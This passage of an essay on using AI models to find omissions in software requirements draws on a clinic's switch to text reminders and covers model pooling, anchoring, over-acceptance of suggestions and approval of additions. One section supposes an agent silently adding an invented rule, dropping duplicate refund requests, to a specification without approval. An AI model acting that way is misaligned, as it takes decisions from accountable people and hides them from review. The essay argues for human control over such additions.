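However, people looking for omissions don't need the models to vote. They can read all the models' suggestions, so an idea that only one model produces still counts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) seems to show the advantage of this. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. Similarly, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models failed on 5.2 per cent of problems in one mathematics benchmark, but on none of 130 science questions.

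Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the benefit of pooling models' answers. If every question has four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random will pick the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time, whereas a model looking for an omission has no options to guess from. Better evidence for pooling is that five models together found most of the listed flaws in a benchmark's task definitions, though a longer list of suspected flaws also tends to include more false alarms.

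Giving the reviewers different information may help more than using different models. One copy of a model could be given the clinic's old letters, another its complaints, and a third its telephone log.

### Does a suggested list narrow people's thinking?

An assistant's list can steer people towards the subjects it covers and away from everything else. Sample objectives may have had this effect on some of the business students, though the evidence was uncertain. Many people using similar models raises a wider concern. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do.

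Such a list could help each person while making the group's ideas less varied. Suppose ten clinic managers are each planning to replace their clinic's letters with text messages. Working alone, each manager thinks of six requirements, and together they think of 20 different ones. When they all use the same assistant, each manager has ten requirements, but together they have only 12 different ones. Eight of the original 20 are now missing from every plan.

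People may also look for reasons to agree with an answer they have already seen. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI that they knew was usually, but not always, right. Giving them useful help proved difficult.

The evidence that suggestions widen people's thinking is more directly about requirements. Participants in the study by Mircea and colleagues accepted many details they had not written themselves, and 20 of the 26 said that none of their revisions had lost any information. But they wrote their own requirements before they saw the model's, so its list could not have anchored them at the start. None of these studies compared people who saw an AI's list first with people who saw it after writing their own.

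Until someone does, it makes sense to apply Bond and colleagues' advice to assistants too and have the clinic's staff write their own lists first, which takes very little effort. The sleep study offers some support for this. It particularly recommends using the AI for quality control, and experts who used it that way often did better than the AI alone on some clinically important counts.

### When people accept a requirement because someone suggested it

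If the clinic's manager accepts a suggested requirement, the manager may have intended it all along or may simply have found it reasonable. Which is more likely depends on how often people accept suggestions they don't need.

Suppose an AI reviewer makes 100 suggestions, of which 20 are real omissions and 80 are unnecessary requirements. If a manager accepts 90 per cent of the real omissions and 30 per cent of the unnecessary requirements, they accept 18 and 24 respectively, so 43 per cent of the accepted suggestions are real omissions. If the manager accepts only 5 per cent of the unnecessary requirements, 18 of the 22 accepted suggestions (82 per cent) are real omissions. A study that reports only how many suggestions people accepted doesn't show how many of them were real omissions.

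Researchers can measure the difference by adding a few suggestions that nobody should want. The internship study included a similar item, about mentoring other employees, and students rated it low, which suggests that people don't welcome everything they are shown. But the survey listed that item without arguing for it. A chatbot can give reasons for each suggestion and answer objections, which may make an unnecessary requirement harder to turn down.

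Talking to a chatbot can change what people say matters to them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a comparison group read fixed AI-written considerations. The conversations temporarily shifted participants' reported priorities towards more personal concerns. Values are much broader than software requirements, so this is only suggestive evidence about specifications. Since the shift was temporary, a simple precaution would be to ask people a few days later whether they still want the requirements they accepted.

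People can form new wishes without an AI. *Dead Code Doesn't Talk* (2026) describes a course in which 60 students demonstrated a game live to campus clients. Several clients said the demonstration had prompted them to ask for features they had not previously thought of wanting. It may have revealed omissions or given the clients new ideas.

Where a wish came from matters less than whether the person would reject a result that ignored it. People like many features they could do without, probably including many that LENS suggested. It is therefore better to ask "Would you send this back if it didn't do that?" than "Would you like this?", and better still to ask what the person would give up for the new requirement.

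Even then, the answer may change, because people's criteria can shift when they see more results, as the practitioners using EvalGen found. Teams could record who proposed each requirement and the reason the responsible person gave for accepting it. If somebody later objects to a requirement, the team can see whether it came from a patient's complaint or from a model's list.

### Who should decide what becomes a requirement?

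A new requirement often makes work for someone, and the assistant may not know who that is. Suppose it proposes that the clinic phone every patient who does not confirm an appointment. That would probably reduce missed appointments, but it could take up the receptionist's whole morning. The manager can ask the receptionist, decide whether the calls are worth the time, and take responsibility for that decision.

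Krentsel and colleagues argue that accountable people should keep authority over consequential decisions of this kind. They also worry about requirements that an agent invents. For example, an agent might decide that a payment system should silently drop duplicate refund requests. If it can add that rule to the specification by itself, later tests will check that the program obeys the rule, and people might never ask who wanted it.

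Some evidence suggests that automatic additions can do harm. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a language model expanded grading criteria that experts had written for research reports. Agreement between automated and human grading then fell by 15 to 20 per cent, probably because the extra wording changed the meaning or emphasis. Short examples in the criteria improved agreement. This is indirect evidence about omissions, because the model elaborated on existing criteria rather than proposing new ones. Yang and colleagues also found that models follow each instruction less reliably as a prompt gets longer, which is another reason not to add everything.

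But requiring approval for every addition would increase the time people spend reviewing requirements, which was already more than five hours per project for half of the practitioners in the *ImReq* study. A manager who has to approve forty trivial changes may also stop reading them properly and approve an important one without scrutiny. Krentsel and colleagues accept that people can delegate routine decisions within set limits, as long as riskier decisions are checked more thoroughly.

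The rule for when to ask a question also works here. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an addition is wrong and undoing it takes five minutes, reviewing it saves half a minute on average, so a two-minute review isn't worth it. The clinic could let the assistant add the clinic's telephone number to every message without asking. It would want to review an addition that sends reminders to the relatives of patients with dementia, because this discloses medical information and the clinic can't take that back.

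The people responsible should choose the low-stakes categories themselves, since an assistant that doesn't know about a risk may also classify it as trivial. At the clinic, the assistant might change wording and layout without approval, while the manager decides anything that affects who receives a message, what it reveals or how much work it creates. The assistant would list its own additions, and the manager would read a sample of them each week. If a change in the sample should have needed approval, the manager would narrow the category.
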